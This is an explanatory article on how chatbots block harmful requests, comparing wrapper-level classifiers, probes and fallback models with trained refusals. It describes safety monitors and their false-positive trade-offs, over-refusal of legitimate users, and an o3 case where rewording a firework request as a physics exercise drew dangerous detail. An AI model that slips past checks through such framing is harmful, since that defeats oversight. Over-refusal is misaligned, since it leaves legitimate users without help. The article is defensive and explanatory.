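# Interface-level fallbacks and model-level refusals in chatbot safety

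## What is the difference between a fallback and a refusal?

Most current chatbots, programs that people talk to in ordinary language, run on a large language model, a neural network that learns from a very large body of text and then generates replies. The companies that run chatbots have to handle messages that ask for something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, and messages that the chatbot misinterprets or cannot interpret. The software around the model can block a message or a reply and show something else instead. The developer can also train the model itself to decline, ask what the user meant, or answer only the safe part.

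An *interface-level fallback* is any response to a problem message, other than the model's own answer, that is triggered by the software around the model. A *model-level refusal* is a decision to decline, wholly or partly, that the model makes while writing its answer, because of its training. "Decision" here means that the computation in one component determines whether the user gets the answer, without implying anything about intention.

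Both approaches are older than today's chatbots. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) surveys the safety of "chit-chat" models, which hold open-ended conversations. It describes a 2020 study in which Xu and colleagues compared several ways to keep such a model from being offensive. Some methods changed the training, such as by cleaning the data or adding examples of good replies to offensive users. Another used a separate program to check both the user's messages and the model's, and returned a prewritten reply whenever it found something offensive. The separate program worked best. Large providers now use both layers, so one message can trigger either layer or both.

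### The path of a message

Someone might ask a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. This is a sensible question for anyone who cleans a bathroom, but it also resembles a request for a toxic gas recipe.

The message first reaches the *wrapper*, the software around the model that checks inputs and outputs and controls what the user sees. The wrapper joins the message to the earlier turns of the conversation and, usually, to a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. It may also pass the message to a *safety classifier*, a separate, usually smaller model that scores text for a kind of harm. If the score crosses a set *threshold*, the wrapper blocks the message, and the main model writes no answer to the question about cleaning products.

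If the message passes, the model generates a response shaped by its training. It may list the dangerous pairs with a warning, ask why the user wants to know, or decline. A refusal at this point is made of tokens the model has generated, like any other answer.

The reply then goes through a second check. Google's guidance for developers recommends classifiers for both the model's input and its output. Input classifiers often target deliberate attempts to get round a content policy, while output classifiers catch harmful text that the model produced unintentionally. An output check can intervene before the user sees any of the reply or partway through it. When a filter on Google's Gemini models blocks a reply, it empties the field that held the text.

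What the user sees depends on the wrapper and the application the developer has built around it. Google warns that a block can leave the application with nothing to show. Most popular chatbots then show a *canned response*, a text written in advance that doesn't change with the details of the message.

A sample in Google's *Safety and content filters* shows how the threshold setting can determine whether a reply is blocked. The sample code instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks it for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter scored the reply 0.72 out of 1 for probability of harassment and 0.31 for severity, and rated both as medium. The code set the strictest threshold, which blocks anything rated low or above, so the program got no text back. The most lenient blocking threshold, which blocks only high ratings, would have allowed the same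 reply.

When a safeguard blocks a legitimate message as harmful, the error is usually called a *false positive*. When the model makes this mistake by declining, researchers call it over-refusal. The opposite error, a false negative, lets harmful text through. A developer who moves the threshold to reduce one kind of error will generally get more of the other.

### Unsafe messages and misunderstood ones

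Much of the older research on fallbacks deals with *breakdowns*, points where the chatbot fails to understand the user correctly, rather than with preventing harm. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, studied breakdowns in RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms, using 8,278 turns from 46 callers. They distinguished *non-understandings*, in which the system obtains no interpretation of what the caller said, from *misunderstandings*, in which it obtains a wrong one and carries on.

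A caller could say "erase reservation" and the system would fail to understand, because its grammar had "cancel" and "delete" but no "erase". Non-understandings like this made up 17.0 percent of turns. Misunderstandings, such as the speech recogniser taking "Thursday morning" for Friday, made up 13.5 percent.

The difference matters because a system can, by definition, detect when it has no interpretation. It can then begin a *repair*, an attempt to get the conversation back on track. RoomLine had ten ways of doing so, including asking the caller to rephrase, listing what the caller could say, staying silent, and moving on to another question. All ten were interface-level fallbacks, since the dialogue software triggered them and used templates for the wording. A misunderstanding doesn't trigger a repair, because the system has an interpretation and no sign that it is wrong.

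Language models have probably made misunderstandings more common relative to non-understandings, because they can produce a fluent reply to almost any input. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to making a model fill in a fixed data format, warns that the model will try to fill the format even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent the contents. It suggests instructing the model to return empty fields or a set sentence when the input does not fit. This turns a misunderstanding into a non-understanding, but only when the model detects the mismatch.

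Unsafe messages and misunderstood ones call for different handling, but a single exchange can involve both problems. Dinan and colleagues reproduce a case from a 2018 study of voice assistants by Bickmore and colleagues. A participant told Apple's Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until ten, and the study rated the potential harm as death. A classifier that looks for harmful text would not flag a sentence about an alarm. In a false positive, by contrast, the safeguard misclassifies a legitimate message and the user receives a safety response.

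Not all refusals are about safety. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorted the refusals in public training datasets into those where the model should not comply and those where it cannot. The "cannot" group includes instructions that make no sense as written and questions about events after the model's training data ends, which the model may have understood. A chatbot could reply "I can't help with that" in any of these cases.

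### Two questions and four cells

We can classify most cases by asking whether a separate component or the answering model decides to step in, and whether the reply is fixed text or written by a model for that message.

| What decides to step in | Fixed text | Words that a model writes for this message |
|---|---|---|
| A separate component | Canned response | Rerouting to a fallback model |
| The answering model | Stock phrase learned in training | Refusal composed for the occasion |

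The top row shows interface-level fallbacks, and the bottom row shows model-level refusals. For the canned response, the wrapper displays a sentence such as "I can't help you with this request" when a classifier's score crosses the threshold. Someone asking about bleach sees the same message as someone asking about nerve gas.

Rerouting still involves a separate decision to block the first model, but a *fallback model*, which is often less capable, then answers in its place. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, gives an example in which a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5 as a possible aid to cyberattacks and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The user may well get a full and useful reply, so a fallback does not necessarily mean that the chatbot turned anyone away. The guide also warns that harmless security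 work can trigger this classifier.

The model generates stock phrases itself, and their wording hardly varies because it has seen them so often in training. Stock phrases and composed refusals can overlap. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) took 256 examples from a safety-training dataset and found that most of the refusals in it open with a standard refusal phrase and then give a reason. A model trained on such data can open with a formula and then compose the rest.

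A refusal that the model composes fits the request. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the published standing instructions for that model, includes a sample in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a very fast blue hedgehog. In the sample reply, the model recognises Sonic, a protected character, declines in half a sentence to draw him, and supplies a skateboarding axolotl instead. Nobody could have stored that reply in advance. Such alternatives are common. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that the models softened their refusals mainly by offering or providing something safer, and much less by showing concern for the user's feelings.

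### Cases that test the scheme

A developer can write a refusal into the system prompt. Google's *System instructions for safety* offers a template that lists prohibited topics and tells the model to say "I am unable to help with this request" if one comes up. The model itself, rather than a separate component, compares the message with the list while it writes, and it can apply the rule too widely or miss a case. The scheme sorts responses by which component applies the rule to the message, so this refusal belongs in the bottom row, next to the stock phrase, even though a person wrote both the rule and the sentence, as with a canned response. It differs from the stock phrase because its wording comes from an instruction and only the habit of following instructions comes from training.

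Hidden instructions are harder to classify. According to Claude's published system prompt, Anthropic may send the model a reminder or warning "when a classifier fires or another condition is met", and the current set includes a cyber warning and an ethics reminder. Suppose the question about cleaning products sets off such a classifier. The wrapper adds a warning to what the model reads but blocks nothing, and the model then answers or declines. If it declines, the result is by definition a model-level refusal, because the words and the final decision are the model's. Yet the model might have answered without the classifier. The first question in the scheme therefore has two answers here, the classifier that flagged the message and the model that declined it. Reporting both is more accurate than forcing the case into a single row.

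A single turn can also involve both a fallback and a refusal, because the fallback model has its own safety training and may decline the request that the wrapper sends it. In Anthropic's system, only a classifier's block automatically triggers the switch to another model, so a refusal written by Claude itself does not lead to a fallback.

### Why the word and the screen do not settle it

The label "refusal" doesn't reliably show whether the model or the wrapper around it declined. When a classifier stops a reply, Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude, marks the result "refusal", although the wrapper made the decision. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, refusals that the model itself writes arrive as ordinary text. Yet Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains the same label as "Claude declined to respond", which reads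 like a description of the model's choice. OpenAI uses the word in almost the opposite way. Its "refusal" field holds the model's own explanation for declining, and a stop by the filter is labelled "content_filter". Researchers also blur the distinction. In 2 percent of their cases, Li and colleagues received an error that indicated a safety filter, and they describe this as in some ways "a maximally bare refusal", although no model wrote it.

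Chatbot users rarely see the labels "fallback" and "refusal", and the message they do see can be much the same whichever layer produced it. Google's example of a canned answer and its system prompt template both have the chatbot say, in nearly identical words, that it cannot help with the request. The canned answer comes from the wrapper, while the model generates the reply that the template asks for.

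Outsiders have to tell fallbacks from refusals by patterns in the replies. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 156,486 replies from 14 models to requests for information about political figures, and 3.3 percent of the replies were refusals. They classed a refusal as canned if exactly the same text came back for a minimum number of different prompts, and as generated otherwise. They assumed that canned texts and error messages come from a moderation rule outside the model, and that generated refusals come from its training. This assumption is reasonable but can fail, because a stock phrase that a model repeats word for word, or a sentence that a system prompt dictates, would also be classed as canned.

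Someone who has received only one reply has no others to compare it with. Asking the chatbot what happened may not help either. Google's filters give the model no feedback when they block its reply, so it has no record of the block unless the wrapper adds a note to the conversation.

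## How does a wrapper decide to step in, and what can it do?

A wrapper usually steps in when a score crosses a threshold. In many older chatbots, the score measures how well a message matches something the chatbot can do, and a low score triggers the fallback. In a safety system, the score measures how likely a message or reply is to be harmful, and a high score triggers the fallback.

### Low scores in an intent-based chatbot

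Many customer-service chatbots work from a list of *intents*, the requests their developer expects. A bank's list might include "check my balance", "report a lost card" and "change my address". The developer writes example phrases for each intent and trains a small classifier on them. When a message arrives, the classifier gives every intent a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. If the highest score is above a threshold, the chatbot runs the script for that intent. Otherwise it falls back, often by asking the user to rephrase.

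Suppose a customer of this imaginary bank writes "the machine ate my card". The classifier might give 0.55 to the lost card, 0.20 to the balance and 0.05 to the address. With a threshold of 0.6, the chatbot asks the customer to try again. With a threshold of 0.5, it starts to cancel the card, which inconveniences the customer if the branch could have returned it in the morning. Raising the threshold produces more non-understandings but fewer misunderstandings. Some developers therefore add a middle band of scores, in which the chatbot asks "Do you want to report a lost card?" before it does anything.

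The score only measures how well the message fits the list. A request for a birthday card could score highly for "report a lost card" because both contain the word "card", and the chatbot would then follow the wrong script. Developers can reduce these errors by training an extra intent on examples of messages that the chatbot can't handle.

A chatbot that runs on a large language model usually has no list of intents, so its wrapper mostly looks for harm instead.

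### What a safety classifier reads

A developer building a safety classifier first has to define the harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the process for one of the company's classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for what to block and what to allow. They produce training data from the rules, train the classifier on it, and check that it still catches harmful requests while letting more benign ones through. To change what the classifier blocks, they rewrite the rules and retrain it.

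Anthropic also adds a safety margin by setting the boundary to catch some requests that are very likely benign, so some false positives are deliberate. When it launched Claude Fable 5, the margin covered almost every question about biology.

A weakness of checking the input and the output separately is that the input classifier has to assess the request without the answer, and the output classifier has to assess an answer that may mean little without the question. For example, "About two spoonfuls per litre" could come from a recipe for lemonade or for something dangerous.

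*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*. It scores the user's message first. As the model writes, the classifier scores the reply in batches of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and generates, using the whole conversation as context. The classifier can stop the reply at any point.

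The researchers set the thresholds by deciding how many refusals to accept. In the early comparisons, they set each system to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The exchange classifier resisted attacks better than the older pair of classifiers but cost about 50 percent more to run, because a larger model had to read every reply.

### Cascades and probes

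A *cascade* reduces computation by running a lightweight classifier on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only on exchanges the first flags. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because an alarm leads to a second check, not directly to a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade of two language models. The smaller model checked every exchange and passed about 10 percent of them to the larger one, using about a third as much compute per exchange. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 units in the first stage and 0.10 in the second, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that total, so any large saving had to come from there.

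They replaced the small model with a *linear probe*. While a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p(harm) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* stands for the activations at the current token, *w* for the weights, *b* for a constant, and σ for a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes its activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the small Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

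The probe has to score every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange can open with several harmless paragraphs, and a probe that learned to treat every token in it as harmful would also flag harmless conversations with similar openings. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They also gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, which left the harmless openings with little influence. The same weighting heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation, which suits a system where a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

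The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but it made different errors, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

Anthropic tested this system in December 2025 on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real messages without affecting what users see. The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic. With a first stage that costs almost nothing, the cost in the example above falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, which matches the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. They compare four systems:

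| System | Compute cost, with the oldest system as 100 | Share of production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

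The clearest gain is in computing overhead. The original system of this type, from 2025, added about 23 percent to the computing needed to run the model. If the oldest system in the table had a similar overhead, the newest would add about 1 percent.

The results for refusals are less clear. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported for the 2025 system, but their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073 percent, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Each figure includes harmful requests that the system correctly stopped, so it is an upper limit on wrongful refusals rather than a false positive rate. The final system wrongly refused at most 5 in every 10,000 messages.

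The last column is based on very few discovered weaknesses. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the cascade of two language models, we would expect fewer than two in the same number of attempts, so the apparent improvement over that cascade could be due to chance.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. The probes in the study monitor only the user's input.

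Their cascade has two thresholds for the probe's score. The system passes messages that score at or below the lower one and treats those at or above the upper one as harmful. If the score falls between them, a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the message. This probe can therefore flag a message by itself, whereas in Anthropic's system an alarm from the probe always leads to a second check.

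Very long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several software projects, and a harmful request can take up a single line. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the harmful requests in long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that scores the text in windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. This probe missed 3 percent, but it wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary long prompts, compared with 0.5 percent for the averaging probe.

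They set the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on an ordinary message counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate security question that looked like an attack. They chose these weights because attacks are rare, they wanted almost no ordinary users to be affected, and occasional false alarms for security specialists seemed acceptable.

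The error rates reflect that choice:

| Type of legitimate message | Wrongly flagged by the chosen probe | Wrongly flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer harmless conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |

A question about how a famous data breach happened is thus about ten times as likely to set off the probe as an everyday coding question. Experts chose the short security questions for their difficulty, so the figures show how the classifiers handle such questions, not how often users ask them.

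These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that Google's system is worse than Anthropic's. Anthropic's 0.05 percent is a share of all its traffic, for a classifier that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google measured errors on test prompts about computer security, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing.

The chosen probe was again far cheaper, performing about as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap for most settings.

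### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that does well in tests can still make a poor alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines monitors for AI agents, cites earlier work in which a detector scored 0.998 out of 1 at telling two sets of examples apart, but the score did not show that it had identified malicious content. In another case, allowing a monitor with a score of 0.94 to intervene could make an agent less successful.

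Even an accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms if harmful messages are rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones.

- It stops 95 of the 100 harmful messages.
- It also stops 0.1 percent of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 legitimate messages.
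- Of about 1,095 interventions, roughly nine in ten affect a legitimate user.

The general formula for the share of interventions that are correct is:

correct share = (r × c) / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

In this formula, *r* is the share of messages that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches, and *f* is its false positive rate. If *f* were 0.01 percent, the classifier in the example would stop about 100 legitimate messages, and around half of its interventions would be correct. If instead 1 percent of messages were harmful, as might happen on a service under attack, about nine in ten of the original classifier's interventions would be correct, even though its accuracy on harmful messages and on legitimate ones would be unchanged.

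The same arithmetic applies to the figures from Cunningham and colleagues. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means 500 refusals per million messages. If 100 of those million messages were harmful and the system caught every one, the other 400 refusals would still go to legitimate users. The actual split depends on the number of harmful messages, which is unknown. The cascade clearly reduces refusals, though. The probe passes about 55,000 exchanges per million to the second stage, which clears more than 99 percent of them.

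### What the wrapper can do after an alarm

If most alarms may be false, the choice of response matters a great deal to legitimate users. A wrapper can do any of the following:

- Show a canned response. This is cheap and predictable, but it leaves the request unanswered.
- Change the subject. RoomLine could move on to another question, and a chatbot made for casual conversation can propose a new topic.
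- Offer options, such as buttons for the most likely intents, a repair that users tend to like.
- Hand the conversation to a person. In customer service, a member of staff takes over the chat.
- Delay the reply while a slower and more accurate check runs.
- Block the request and return no answer.
- Send the request to a fallback model.

A person can also approve or reject a single step without taking over the conversation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to pause any that are ambiguous or high-risk until someone approves them. If nobody is available to review an action, the software should refuse it.

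Wrappers can also let the model answer but change how it behaves. Anthropic, for example, sends Claude hidden reminders. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained that model with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can turn on in higher-risk settings.

A fallback model makes false positives less disruptive, but using one is safe only if it is too weak to give the dangerous help the first model could have given. Anthropic therefore sets the response separately for each model and each kind of harm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a question to Fable 5 is flagged, the company's apps send it to Opus 4.8 if it concerns offensive security, and to the newer Opus 5 if it concerns dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Opus 5 does not switch models over biology, because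 Anthropic considers it less capable in that field than Fable 5.

### Anthropic's fallback, step by step

Suppose a company has built a security tool on Claude Fable 5, and an employee asks the tool to explain a suspicious program. The tool sends the request to Anthropic's programming interface, or API.

The developer has to turn on the fallback by adding a setting to each request. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide published at the model's June launch, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that the fallback can't be turned on for a whole account. A "try again" button that builds its own request can leave the setting out, and so can a secondary agent that the main one starts. Without the setting, the user gets a refusal and no second answer.

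If a classifier flags the employee's request, the API labels the block with a category. Anthropic currently uses five:

- "cyber", for help with cyberattacks
- "bio", for biological harm
- "frontier_llm", for help with building competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning
- "general_harms", for other breaches of the usage policy

The June guide listed only "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction". The category can also be empty.

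A block is technically a successful response, not an error, so software that watches only for errors will miss it. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately.

The block can come before the model has written anything, in which case the reply is empty, or partway through its answer. If it comes partway through and no fallback model is set, Anthropic tells developers to throw away the unfinished text. If a fallback is set and the tool displays text as the model writes it, the words already on the screen stay there and the second model continues from them. If the tool instead waits for the complete answer, the API drops the unfinished part and the second model starts again.

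The API then retries the request on another model within the same call. By default, it picks the model that Anthropic recommends for the category. Developers can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order. The default setting has no recommended fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, so the refusal stands. The user also gets a refusal if every model in the list declines or if the fallback model is too busy. A tool can therefore return more refusals under heavy use than it did in testing.

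If the retry succeeds, the response includes the name of the model that answered and a log of all the attempts. A separate marker shows where one model took over from another and which category caused the switch. Whether people see any of this depends on the application. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes evaluators who tested Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code recorded the switch in a log but not in the text of the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8.

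Suppose the employee asks a follow-up question. The API has recorded which model answered, and for about an hour it sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. Anthropic calls this *sticky routing*. It makes sense because the flagged message is still part of the conversation and would probably trigger the classifier again. But even a harmless follow-up, such as a request to shorten the explanation, can go to the less capable model. These later answers carry no marker for the switch, because no model declined on that turn, but the response still names the model that wrote it. For this routing, Anthropic stores a fingerprint computed from the conversation, not the text of the messages, and it warns that the routing may not always hold.

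Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, competing-model or reasoning classifiers block before any output, to discourage people from probing the safeguards on a large scale. It says these were the categories with low false positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for cybersecurity or general harms blocks at that stage, which suggests that it expects more of them to be mistakes.

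Unlike the API, Anthropic's own apps switch models by default. They show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when it limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models. It made those switches visible after what the blogger Simon Willison described as a huge outcry.

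Users can turn the switching off. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a harmless question about a document can trigger one if the document contains something suspicious.

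### OpenAI's additional checks

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but users may notice a delay. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* explains that classifiers for cyber and biological misuse check the output as the model generates it. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. If that model flags the output as disallowed, the user never sees it.

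OpenAI added classifiers for Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 series. Like Anthropic's and Google's probes, these classifiers read the model's activations. An earlier OpenAI system for biology began with a fast filter that checked only the topic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first stage of their cascade instead checks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

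In June 2026, the content of a request or answer, or an account's recent activity, could trigger an additional safety check in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. During the check, the user could see the message "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." The answer continued if it passed, but if it failed, the screen showed "This content can't be shown." OpenAI stated that the notice did not by itself mean the user had broken any rules.

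During the wait, the user could choose to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that did not use these checks. OpenAI promised that this control would not change models silently. It offered the retry because it expected the stricter safeguards to hinder legitimate users. OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards on Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models.

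A user wrongly flagged by Anthropic's classifier therefore usually gets an answer straight away, but from a weaker model. A user wrongly flagged by OpenAI's first check can either wait and possibly get the stronger model's answer, or take the weaker model's answer sooner. The delay is worthwhile only if the second check corrects many of the first one's mistakes.

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covered ChatGPT as well as Codex and the API. It still described the delay and the possibility of a withheld answer, but no longer mentioned the retry on a faster model. This omission does not show whether OpenAI had removed the option.

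Developers who use OpenAI's API get a less detailed signal than Anthropic's customers do. When OpenAI's system blocks suspicious cyber activity, the API returns an error with the code "cyber_policy". If an organisation has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data, OpenAI can block a single request, and the error can arrive in the middle of an answer. For other customers, the error means OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access to the model after repeated suspicious activity.

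When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added a monitor for harmful actions that the model might take without the user's permission. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, for example to run code or browse the web. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

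## How is a model trained to refuse, and when does the training fail?

A model-level refusal comes from the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that also produce its ordinary answers, whereas a wrapper blocks a message because of a rule or threshold that someone can look up. After its first round of training, a language model only continues whatever it reads. Given the question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, it might answer, or it might add five more questions as if it were writing a quiz. Developers later train the model to answer and refuse in a stage called *post-training*.

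### Examples and preferences

Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate examples. Developers collect prompts and write the reply they want for each, or have another model write it. For the cleaning question, the reply might list the dangerous pairs and add a warning. For a request to gas a neighbour, it would be a refusal. The model predicts each reply one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the example's tokens more likely. The model then tends to refuse prompts that resemble those paired with refusals in the data.

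The training examples don't show which feature of a prompt called for the refusal. If the word "poison" appears only in prompts that end in a refusal, the model can learn to react to the word instead of the danger. The model also learns the wording of the examples, and Xu and colleagues used this effect in 2020 to train a chatbot to reply with a stock phrase.

Imitation shows the model good replies but no bad ones. *Preference training* uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict these choices. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the chatbot on the pairs themselves by making this quantity as small as possible:

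loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

- *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* the preferred reply and *y⁻* the rejected one.
- *π(y | x)* is the probability that the model in training produces reply *y* to prompt *x*.
- *π₀(y | x)* is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.
- *β* is a positive number that controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. A larger value keeps it closer.
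- *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, as it does in the probe.

When training starts, the model and the copy are identical, so the expression in square brackets equals 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the preferred reply is a refusal, and training doubles its probability and halves the probability of the harmful answer. With β set to 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

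The same formula can teach a model not to refuse. For the cleaning question, the useful answer should be the preferred reply and the refusal the rejected one. If the data contains too few such pairs, the model can lower its loss by refusing almost everything that sounds dangerous.

### Written policies

People who compare replies often disagree about which is better, so developers write down the principles to apply. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own replies using a list of written principles, and developers train it on the revised versions. A model also uses the principles to choose the less harmful of two replies, so people don't have to label each pair used in preference training.

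OpenAI's method, *deliberative alignment*, teaches a model to reason about a policy before it answers. OpenAI used it for o1 and o3, two models that write out their reasoning first. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI produces the training examples:

1. The developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
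2. A reasoning model writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out examples with unsafe answers.
4. The developers remove the policy from the prompt and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.

A model trained to refuse learns to apply the policy from memory, whereas it reads a rule in the system prompt afresh in each conversation. A developer can change a system prompt rule in a minute but has to train the model again to change a learned policy.

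### From hard refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour classified the user's request. If a prompt asked for advice on wrongdoing, or looked too much like such a request, the model was supposed to refuse outright. Otherwise it answered in full. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI consider this appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 in 2023. But for dual-use subjects such as virology, the policy's writers had to choose between refusing nearly all questions and risking dangerous answers.

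The new policy, *safe completion*, shifts the test to whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but may not give usable instructions. A user's stated intent still matters, so if someone writes that they want to blow up a building, the model should decline even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

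In the imitation stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows. The model generates replies to safety-related prompts, and two graders score each one from 0 to 1. One score, *s*, measures how well the reply complies with the safety policy. The other, *h*, measures how helpful it is. The reward is their product:

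r = h × s

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by offering good alternatives and a clear explanation when it can't. These invented scores show how the reward works:

| Reply to a dual-use question | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful answer with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
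| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If the developers added the scores instead of multiplying them, the dangerous instructions would earn 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, almost the same. Multiplication gives a clearly unsafe reply no reward, however useful it is, and rewards a safe, helpful reply more than a bare refusal.

### One question under both kinds of training

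Yuan and colleagues illustrate the change with a user who asks for exact specifications for igniting a firework composition electrically from a distance. Someone preparing a licensed display could need them, but so could someone building a bomb.

o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse outright, received two prompts asking for the same information. The first read like a physics exercise, and o3 gave a full technical answer. The second began "Tell me how to", and o3 classified the request in its reasoning as help with a weapon and replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The training failed to stop the dangerous detail in the first case, and in the second it would have left a legitimate technician without help.

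GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, received the first wording. It declined to give specific figures on the grounds that they could enable harm, and referred the user to fire-safety standards, licensed professionals and the manufacturers' data. It also offered to draft questions for a supplier or set out the calculation with symbols in place of numbers.

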